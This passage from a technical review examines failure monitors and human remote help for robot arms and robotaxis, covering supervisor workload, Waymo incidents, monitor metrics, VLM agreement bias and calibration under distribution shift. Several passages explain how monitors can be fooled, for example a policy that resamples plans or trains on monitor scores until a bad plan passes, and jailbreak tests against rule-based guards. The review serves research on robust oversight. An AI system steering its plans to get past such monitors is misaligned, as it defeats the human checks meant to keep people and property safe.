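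In a second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with faults that took different times to fix. One version showed only the fault that was quickest to fix, which in theory clears the most faults. Overall, people did no better with it than with the full list. The team suspected that people lose time when a program decides which robot they must attend to next. The program might also have sent people to robots further apart, but *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (2014) reanalysed the data and found no support for that explanation.

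People who used the list also overlooked more victims, 15 on average compared with 11 for those who saw the oldest alarm first, and they reported more frustration. Finding victims was their main task, so the alarms seem to have drawn attention away from it.

All of those alarms were genuine, but a real monitor would raise some false alarms and miss some failures. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny tested these errors separately by simulating a team of four ground robots with an automated adviser that was 60% or 90% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. The distinction matters because a supervisor who gets many false alarms may start to answer late or dismiss calls without reading them, while one who knows that the monitor misses failures has to keep watching the robots between calls, which defeats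 much of the purpose of having a monitor.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

A simple rule divides the time a robot works alone by the time a person spends on it at each call:

$$N \approx \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{call}}}$$

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) attributes this rule to Olson and Wood. In their simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though they expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

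The rule shows that false alarms reduce the number of robots one person can supervise. Suppose a robot runs four-second plans one after another and its monitor flags 14% of them, as in the earlier example with 140 alarms per 1,000 plans. The robot then works for about 29 seconds between calls. If each call takes 15 seconds, one person can supervise two robots. If the monitor raised only the 45 true alarms, the same person could supervise six.

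Even these numbers are too high, because they leave the supervisor no free time and assume that calls never overlap. If calls arrive at random from a large fleet and vary in length in the way that standard queueing models assume, the average wait for one supervisor is

$$t_{\text{queue}} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,T_{\text{call}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 15-second calls, a robot waits 15 seconds on average if the supervisor is busy half the time, but 135 seconds if the supervisor is busy 90% of the time. A company that cuts staff until everyone is almost fully occupied will therefore have slow answers.

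A program can help by choosing which robot the person should attend to. *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) learns a user's priorities from their choices when they have only a few robots, then applies those priorities to a larger fleet. In a study with 12 people, this helped them with a simulated navigation task. The program imitates the choices the person would make with unlimited attention, so it will also copy any bad priorities. Another reason for caution is that Lewis and colleagues' participants gained little from having a program choose for them.

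Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has far more vehicles per remote assistant than these experiments would suggest. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each assistant answers a request from whichever car needs help and then returns to a shared pool, rather than monitoring particular cars.

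A shared pool of people to answer requests works well when the requests are unrelated. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in requests created a backlog and that late answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

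An average call rate would not have predicted this, because one event made many cars uncertain at once. Robots that share a policy and a monitor could have the same problem if, for example, a supplier changed the shape of a cup. Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would ask for help less often. That shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload and can take vehicles out of service when it gets too high.

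### Is it safe to stop and wait?

A robot arm that hasn't yet touched a cup can usually hold still for as long as the person needs to answer. This is a major advantage of checking a plan before it runs, because a slow answer mostly just delays the task.

Only the first plan of a task starts from rest. Later plans begin wherever the previous one ended, perhaps with the cup tilted in the air. If the cup is losing 20 millilitres a second, an arm that freezes for 15 seconds while someone works out what is happening will spill 300 millilitres, about a full glass. The arm should level the cup or set it down, then call. The reserve stopping manoeuvres described earlier guarantee that the arm comes to rest, but not that its load is stable. A monitor could require each plan to end in a position the robot can safely hold for longer than a person normally takes to answer.

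A vehicle in traffic has less choice. At 30 miles per hour it covers about 13 metres a second, so a remote assistant can't help with an imminent collision. Stopping in the lane may avoid that collision but create another hazard. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, it stopped in the traffic lane, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a remote assistant later directed it to the kerb. Stopped vehicles can also trap one another. According to a post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to move particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately can't easily work out that order.

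In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they handle such situations. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The table combines the companies' replies with the delays collected in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

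| Company | What the remote person can do | What the vehicle does without help | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another | Not stated | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Stays stopped, and staff may come in person | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
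| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state if the connection fails | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive | Not stated | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Keeps driving, or pulls over if the connection fails | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |

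These delays cover only $t_{\text{link}}$. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", so most of the wait is the person's response time. A quarter-second delay matters much more to someone steering remotely than to someone answering a question.

In its reply, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says remote driving lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo says it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in its reply that nobody had used the tool outside training.

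### What should a request contain?

A person who receives only an alarm has to work out the whole problem from scratch. For the cup of water, a usable request for help might contain the following.

| Part of the request | Example | Why the person needs it |
|---|---|---|
| View | Live images from the room and wrist cameras | To check the scene for themselves |
| Proposed plan | The gripper's path drawn over the image | To see what they would be approving |
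| Predicted outcome | "Fingers inside the rim" | To judge a result that hasn't happened yet |
| Reason for doubt | "The user may want the handle grasp" | To know where to look |
| Options | Handle, rim, neither, take over | To answer quickly, or reject all the plans |
| Time left | "Cup on table, no time limit" | To choose between a quick answer and a careful one |

Several vehicle companies already send their human assistants some of this information. Motional's reply describes a car that stops, sends the assistant a proposed plan and information about the situation, and lets the assistant approve the plan or draw up another. Zoox's assistants can see what the car senses and plans to do.

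How the human gives help also matters. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people help simulated vehicles past road works, with up to four requests at once. They compared path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance, and people resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. Someone helping a robot arm could similarly pick one of several plans, mark a point to grasp or steer the gripper. Picking a plan should be quickest if one of the plans is good.

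The predicted outcome is the most useful part of the request and the hardest to verify. A person can compare a description of the current scene with the camera image, but there is no image of a movement that hasn't happened. If FOREWARN's description is "the robot grasps the cup by the handle" when the plan would put the robot's fingers in the water, someone who reads only that description will probably approve the plan. Wu and colleagues found that wrong descriptions were fairly common in the bag task, but no supervisor relied on them, so the tests don't show how often they would mislead a person.

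A person can judge predicted video directly, but it can still mislead them because it comes from the same world model. If the model wrongly predicts a clean grasp, the video will show one. The video may also lack important detail. GPT-4o, for instance, did much worse with images decoded from FOREWARN's predictions than with real ones. People may read blurry images better than GPT-4o did, but they can't see a finger that is missing from the image. Drawing the planned path on the live image is a useful cross-check because the path comes straight from the policy, so an error in the world model can't change it.

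### When the person is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped opposite a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

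The car had stopped correctly and asked a clear question, but the person's answer led it to break the law. Estimates of the value of calling a human should therefore include the chance that the person makes things worse, not only the chance that they fail to help.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the advice is a path, because the vehicle can check it against what its sensors detect. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But in the school bus case, the car asked whether the signals were active because it wasn't sure, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A robot arm would be in the same position if it asked whether a cup was full and the person said no.

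Markey's office suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. The NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines can't explain this error. Outdated images also seem unlikely if the car was waiting opposite a bus whose signals stayed on, but the NTSB hasn't ruled anything out.

The mix of calls suggests why people might approve bad plans, though one wrong answer doesn't show how often they do. When bad plans are rare, most flagged plans are good, so a supervisor who approved everything could be right nine times out of ten, and score well in a random audit, while catching no bad plans. To detect over-approval, a company has to measure errors separately on calls about bad plans, perhaps by mixing in recorded plans that are known to fail.

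Companies also measure speed. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long they take to resolve a request. A company needs both measures to staff its centres, but pressure to answer quickly could encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes.

Another way to judge help is by its effect on the task. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies people with different levels of expertise who supervise a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. Each person can intervene once per mission. The researchers record when the person intervenes and where they send the robot, then simulate what follows. The same approach could show whether a supervisor's correction to an arm's plan worked better than the plan they rejected.

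### What companies disclose about human help

Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. May Mobility argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies. Waymo called them trade secrets but said requests per mile had fallen. Motional disclosed only what its requests were about. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This shows that Motional's cars handle those obstacles better, but not that they need less help overall.

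Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the assistants' time per ride. If 70 assistants are on duty around the clock, they work 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The true figure is lower, since assistants also wait for calls and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. But the limit is too high to show whether a car rarely needs help or needs it on every trip.

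Waymo also argues that the number of requests isn't very informative, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the share of requests in which an answer changed what the car did. Markey also asked for that share and didn't get it.

Working conditions are better documented. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The companies describe training, drug tests and fatigue policies at length, but their replies include no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether assistants make more mistakes at the end of a 12-hour shift.

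Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The companies emphasize instead that the car remains in control. The school bus incident supports Koopman's approach. The car stopped correctly and asked a sensible question, so a test of the car alone would have found no fault.

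## How is a monitor tested, and what can the results show?

Researchers usually test a monitor on recorded robot runs. They label each run as a success or a failure and check whether the monitor's alarms match. A good result shows that the monitor's score is related to failure. It seldom shows that the monitor rarely misses failures, because most tests contain too few of them. It also often shows little about single plans, because the labels describe whole runs.

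### What each measure leaves out

The evidence that a monitor works is often limited to one or two of these measures, but a useless monitor can score well on any one of them.

| Measure | Meaning | How a useless monitor can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-failure rate | Share of bad plans that the monitor accepts | Reject every plan |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable plans that it rejects or escalates | Accept every plan |
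| Area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) | Chance that a random bad plan gets a worse score than a random good one | Recognise difficult tasks or long runs instead of bad plans |
| Coverage | Share of cases in which the right option stays on the list | Keep every option |
| Warning time | How early the alarm comes | Raise an alarm at the first step |
| Help rate | Share of plans, steps or tasks with a call to a person | Never call |
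| Task success with help | Share of tasks completed when a person can step in | Call every time |

Balanced accuracy gives only 0.5 to a monitor that accepts or rejects everything, but it ignores timing. Römer and colleagues point out that a monitor can be accurate by waiting until the last step, when its warning is no longer useful. They therefore proposed a score that gives less credit to late alarms. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use this version:

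$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\Bigl(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\Bigr) \;+\; \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{success}}}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, $T_i$ is the run's length, and $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the start, if it never raises one, or if it identifies every failure correctly but only at the end of the run.

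ReAP is a monitor that predicts how an action chunk will change the scene before the robot executes it. Liu and colleagues compared it with eight other monitors on simulated household tasks, using two VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA. The table shows four of the results. Alarm time is given as a fraction of the run, and a missed failure counts as 1. The two error rates can be calculated from the other three columns.

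| Monitor and policy | Missed failures | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger, π0 | 1% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| ReAP, π0 | 23% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 31% | 7% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 19% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings of any monitor on π0, but only because it raised an alarm in almost every run. FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, but its alarms came late. A buyer who looked at only warning time or only accuracy would miss these weaknesses.

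Papers also define detection time differently. Römer and colleagues calculate it only from the failures a monitor catches. By that definition, FIPER's alarm time on OpenVLA would be about 0.73 instead of 0.81. Seligmann and colleagues introduced another measure, which describes the trade-off between accurate and early detection without depending on a single threshold.

None of these timing measures shows whether a person could still help. An alarm a third of the way through a one-minute run comes at 20 seconds, which is too late if the cup fell at 15 seconds. To measure whether a warning came in time, researchers must also record when the failure happened or became unavoidable.

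### Good rankings, frequent alarms

A high ROC-AUC means that a monitor ranks cases well, but it doesn't mean that an operator will get reliable alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the robot's camera image with a black rectangle, and OpenVLA's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal values to recognise the last steps before a failure.

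The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.97, which is probably too high because the training and test runs started from the same positions. Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of steps in runs with a normal image would exceed it, but the classifier still raised an average of 3.3 warnings per normal-image run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often failed with a normal image too.

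In another condition, Mahato and Ren changed the image's colours, and none of the 100 runs failed, so they could not calculate an ROC-AUC. A test without failures can measure a monitor's false alarms but not how well it detects failures.

### A clock can look like a good monitor

In many simulated tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until the time limit. A monitor can therefore appear to predict failure just by tracking elapsed time. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of tasks, an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When runs were compared only up to the length of the shortest one for each task, elapsed time had an ROC-AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

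The same problem affects monitors that add up their scores during a run. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores made detection more accurate but much later, and concluded that the summed score separates out failed runs mainly because those runs last longer.

A monitor can also score well by recognising difficult tasks. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time on an easy task and 90% of the time on a hard one, and attempts each equally often. A monitor that gives every run of the hard task the same high score, and every run of the easy task the same low score, would have an ROC-AUC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this by comparing each failed run only with successful runs of the same task.

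### What can 30 bad plans show?

Suppose a monitor rejects all 30 bad plans in a test. If its true missed-failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

A monitor that rejects all 30 bad plans in a test could still miss almost one in ten bad plans overall. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, it would have to reject all of 299 bad plans.

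Only the bad plans in a test help measure how often a monitor misses failures. If 5% of a policy's plans are bad, a test of 300 plans contains about 15 bad ones. Even if the monitor catches them all, its true missed-failure rate could be as high as 18%. FOREWARN accepted none of the bad cup plans under the original instruction, but there were only about ten, so its true rate could be as high as 26%.

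Success rates from a small number of trials are just as uncertain. A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A team needs about 80 trials of each robot to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to separate them reliably.

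Hundreds of trials may not be enough to confirm a small improvement. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, built HDH, a small network that chooses between two action chunks. In 600 simulated runs per method, HDH raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%. If the runs were independent, the true effect could range from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 8. Both methods started from the same positions, so comparing matched runs might narrow this range.

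These calculations also assume independent errors, but errors within a run tend to be related, so a hundred plans from ten runs provide less evidence than a hundred plans from a hundred runs. Jadhav and colleagues therefore treat each run as one unit when they calculate uncertainty.

Choosing settings after seeing the results makes a monitor look better than it is. Römer and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold type and time window that scored best across their test environments. This treats the monitors alike but probably inflates all their scores. Jadhav and colleagues designed their monitor on one set of tasks, fixed its settings, and then tested it once on each of five other sets. On four of the five, it ranked failures better than an otherwise identical monitor without updates. This is more convincing than a result chosen from many attempts.

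### Nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done

Once a monitor starts stopping plans, the robot's owner can't see whether those plans would have failed, and so can't tell how well the monitor works. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the monitor flags 45 bad plans and 95 good ones and accepts 5 bad ones. If the robot never runs a flagged plan, the owner sees only 5 failures in 860 plans and doesn't know that the monitor caught 45 of the 50 bad plans. A monitor that flagged 140 plans at random would leave the same record if only 0.6% of the policy's plans were bad.

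In the laboratory, researchers can let the robot continue after an alarm, or run the monitor later on recordings. They then know how every run ended, but not what would have happened if the robot had executed a different plan. Hsieh and colleagues could label only the chunks the robot executed, using the final outcome of the run.

Even that label is uncertain. HDH estimates the chance that the task will succeed if the robot executes a chunk and then continues with its usual policy. If that chance is 70%, the chunk will still get the label "failure" three times in ten. To measure the chunk's quality, researchers would have to repeat it many times from the same starting point. This is easy in simulation but nearly impossible in the real world, where they would have to recreate situations such as a half-spilled cup.

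Missing outcomes can also mislead a monitor that keeps learning. Jadhav and colleagues adjust their monitor's alarm threshold $\tau$ after each successful run:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,(F - 0.1)$$

$F$ is 1 if the successful run raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The method assumes the outcome of every run is available. If a person took over after every alarm, false alarms would go unrecorded, so $F$ would always be 0. Each success would lower the threshold by 0.005, and the robot would call for help more and more often.

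One remedy is to run a random share of the rejected plans. If the owner ran 28 of the 140 flagged plans and 9 failed, the estimate would be 45 bad plans among all 140, which happens to be correct. But a sample this small would be consistent with anywhere from about 22 to 73 bad plans, so the missed-failure rate could be between roughly 6% and 18%. The owner can do this only where failure is harmless, and running rejected plans over an empty table doesn't show how well the monitor judges plans near a laptop.

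Simulation can supply outcomes for dangerous plans too. *Verify2Act* (2026) labels plans for 42 real scenes by simulating every valid plan, so even plans that no robot would choose get a label. But a plan that works in simulation can fail on the robot. In the paper's real trials, wrong plans caused failures in at most 7% of trials, while correct plans failed during execution in 17% to 47%, depending on the system. A simulator that models contact or liquids badly would label some of those failed plans as good.

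People can label rejected plans without running them, but they then have to predict the outcome, as the monitor does. If they watch video from the monitor's world model, they may repeat its mistakes. They may also agree with the monitor's verdict simply because they know it. Having two people label each plan independently, without seeing the verdict, would at least show how often people disagree. Wan and colleagues note that papers report a model's agreement with human labellers far more often than the labellers' own error rate.

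### Does a convenient verdict tell us less?

*No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues, describes a trade-off between a method's availability (how easily, early and often it can give verdicts) and its credibility (how much we can learn about the task from a high score). Human judgement takes a lot of effort to obtain but is closest to what the user wants. A policy's own signals take almost no effort to obtain, but they describe the policy and are only indirect evidence of whether the task will succeed. Trained models fall between the two.

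This is a pattern in the literature, not a measured law, and it has exceptions. Written rules can be easy to check and highly informative, according to the survey, if they fit the task and the robot perceives the scene correctly. In Liu and colleagues' tests on π0, random network distillation, which needs no examples of failure, had about the same balanced accuracy as ReAP.

The survey also argues that a monitor that can stop a robot must meet a stricter standard than a tool that ranks policies. Occasional errors tend to average out in a ranking, but one wrong acceptance at run time can break something. Wan and colleagues add that a run-time monitor may face plans found by searching for its weaknesses, so even a rare blind spot can matter.

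That second argument depends on how the robot uses the monitor. A fixed policy that proposes one plan doesn't search for bad plans that the monitor will pass, but a robot that keeps drawing new plans until one passes can end up doing so. Suppose its policy produces only bad plans and the monitor misses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten plans passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A policy trained to get high scores from the monitor would find such plans even more effectively.

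Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics that would make claims about such tools easier to check. Published monitors report some of them.

| Proposed metric | Do published monitors report it? |
|---|---|
| Number of independent runs in each condition | Usually |
| Missed failures and false alarms separately, with counts | Often as rates, less often with counts |
| Whether the runs came from a person, a script or the policy itself | Usually |
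| Agreement with human labels, and between two labellers | The two-labeller figure is rare |
| Whether scores match actual success rates | Rarely, as many scores aren't probabilities |
| Extra error on a new type of robot | Rarely |
| Share of a training gain that other verifiers confirm | Only relevant if the policy trains on the score |
| Change in the monitor's error as the policy trains | Partly, in Yuan and colleagues' counts before and after corrections |
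| Bad behaviour accepted under a deliberate search | For RoboGuard's written rules, through jailbreaks, but not yet for learned verifiers, according to the survey |

A monitor can be less accurate on predicted video than on real video. Wan and colleagues describe a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two on the same tasks. A monitor that judges predicted outcomes therefore needs to be tested on predictions.

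A single calibration figure can also hide errors. Suppose a model is always 80% confident, but is right 90% of the time early in a task and 70% of the time later. These errors can cancel out, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on average. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in language-model agents and recommend checking calibration at several points during a task.

### Is there a shared benchmark?

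FailBench is a broad shared test of whether VLMs can recognise robot failures, but it covers only finished attempts. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which are real, and about three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 models the instruction and a recording, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The table shows five of the models.

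| Model | Average balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, contact-rich assembly | Failures caught, failure-only source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 | 30% |
| RoboFAC | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100% |

RoboFAC caught every failure in the last column because it labelled almost everything a failure. The specialised detectors did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five of the detectors with the models they were built from, and all five did worse than those models.

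The models were good at noticing whether an object had moved but poor at judging contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. Cropping the recording to the important area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 percentage points. A model that can't tell from a real recording whether the gripper made contact will probably also struggle to judge contact in a prediction.

Navasardyan and colleagues say that judging plans before they run needs its own benchmark. *Guardian* includes test sets that distinguish planning errors from execution errors, but each set comes from a single collection effort.

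The closest thing to a shared test of monitors that work during a run is a comparison by Liu and colleagues. The results depend heavily on the policy. On the same benchmark, the logpZO score had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 with π0 and 0.53 with OpenVLA. A new monitor, ReAP, had the best combined score with all four policies tested, but Liu and colleagues developed it themselves.

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked five such benchmarks for shortcuts, lack of statistical significance, gradual overfitting and dependence on the source of the training data. LIBERO failed more than one check. RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa failed fewer, though researchers cite them much less often as evidence of progress. The audit covered the scores of robot policies, but a monitor's score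 can also depend on shortcuts, as the clock's did on LIBERO tasks.

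## Why do monitors approve bad plans?

Monitors often approve bad plans because the models inside them are biased towards approval, because conditions have changed since engineers set the threshold, or because the monitor misses the same problems as the policy. A robot that keeps proposing plans may also find one that passes by mistake, and a correct approval can be out of date by the time the arm moves.

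### Vision-language models approve too easily

A VLM that judges whether a task went well tends to conclude that it did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this agreement bias. In the study, 14 models judged about 1,300 recorded attempts by software agents at tasks such as shopping online or using desktop programs. The table shows results for five of the models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a two-step method the paper proposes as a remedy.

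| Model | Missed failures (ordinary, two-step) | False alarms (ordinary, two-step) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66%, 49% | 4%, 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60%, 35% | 4%, 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45%, 24% | 6%, 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36%, 22% | 10%, 13% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 22%, 13% | 14%, 15% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted two-thirds of the failed attempts but rejected only 4% of the successful ones. Stronger models accepted fewer failures, though GPT-5 still accepted more than one in five. The GPT models were also lenient towards agents that ran on other companies' models, so favouring their own work can't be the whole explanation.

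Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't remove the bias. If a model has a 40% chance of recognising a particular failure, the majority of three answers is right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time. On the web tasks, voting raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 48%.

The choice of labels made more difference. On the same tasks, the model caught 47% of failures when it could answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", but 36% without the "partial success" option. FOREWARN's monitoring prompt also has only two labels, so it might miss fewer failures with a third.

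Andrade and colleagues think that VLMs have good knowledge of what success looks like but don't use it properly once they see an attempt. Their method therefore first gives the VLM only the task and the starting image, and asks it to describe what a good attempt would involve. The VLM then receives this description and the attempt, and gives its verdict. For the cup of water, the description might already include keeping fingers out of the water when the VLM sees a plan that puts them there.

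Another test of the two-step method used a simulated robot that had to fit an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. A VLM supervised a diffusion policy and could make it replan. On its own, the policy completed the task in 24% of runs, compared with 16% with the ordinary VLM and 32% with the two-step version. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per method. If so, the policy had only four fewer successes with the ordinary VLM than on its own, which could be chance. The VLM also judged movements that had already happened, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on predicted outcomes.

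Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar leaning in Gemma-4-31B, one of the best models on FailBench, when they read its reasoning about robot recordings. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful detail, but the model still answered "success". When a toy lay at the opening of a drawer, the model wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" without resolving the question. In another recording, one camera seemed to show some grapes in the gripper, while two others showed them on the table. The model concluded that the robot had picked them up.

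This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors. But the researchers also measured the reasoning and found it was longer for wrong answers (1,868 characters on average) than for right ones (1,464), so the errors didn't come from too little reasoning. In the web and desktop tests, by contrast, turning on reasoning raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught from 55% to 64%. Neither study included the most capable current models, which may be less lenient.

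### Do well-calibrated models know when to ask?

Chowdhury and Au (2026) are more hopeful in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation*. They evaluated six VLMs on recordings of real robots and propose having the VLM judge whether it can complete a task and, if it can't, pause and hand over to a human operator. In their view, well-calibrated VLMs "know exactly when to ask for help". The article is three pages long and its abstract gives no error rates, so this claim needs checking against larger tests.

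Calibrated confidence isn't enough to decide when to call a human. If 70% of a robot's plans succeed and the model gives every plan a 70% chance of success, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which plans are bad. The model must also give bad plans lower scores than good ones.

On FailBench, current VLMs judge recorded attempts only moderately well, and none had a balanced accuracy above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 might catch 60% of bad plans and accept 60% of good ones. Among 1,000 plans of which 50 are bad, it would approve 20 bad plans and stop 380 good ones. FailBench doesn't measure calibration, so it doesn't directly refute Chowdhury and Au. But its recordings show how each attempt ended, which a monitor judging a plan in advance can't see.

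Specialised training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. RoboFAC's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on their own test, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues calculate that a model would score nearly the same by answering "failure" to almost everything, as RoboFAC does.

Calibration still helps decide when to act on a model's confidence. Yuan and colleagues' calibrated system executed fewer failing plans than FOREWARN in the ambiguous cup trials, partly because it called for help more often. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that a calibrated VLM can limit its errors by asking for help more often but can't identify exactly which plans need a human.

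### New objects, cameras and policies

Exchangeability fails when the robot meets plans of a kind that the calibration examples didn't include. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold from 19 bad plans, so that the monitor should miss at most 5% of later ones. The household then buys glass mugs, and a fifth of the bad plans now involve them. If the monitor misses all of those, its overall miss rate can reach

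$$(1-w)\,\varepsilon + w = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 = 24\%$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the original limit and $w$ is the share of bad plans that involve the new mugs.

A robust threshold allows for this worst case. If the mugs account for 2% of bad plans, a 3% limit on the familiar ones keeps the total below 5%. The stricter limit requires 33 recorded bad plans instead of 19 and causes more false alarms. But if the mugs account for 5% or more, the engineer can guarantee the original 5% limit only by having the robot call a person about every plan.

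Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured how SAFE, the classifier on a policy's hidden states, performs when conditions change. They trained and calibrated it on familiar runs, then tested it on changes such as new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their system, also called SAFECAST, adds altered runs to the data. To make these runs, they add objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and record the result.

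The table gives each monitor's F1 score, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of failures caught. The first column shows the score of a useless monitor that flags every run.

| Policy | Flag every run | SAFE | Altered runs for threshold only | Altered runs for training only | Altered runs for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
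| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
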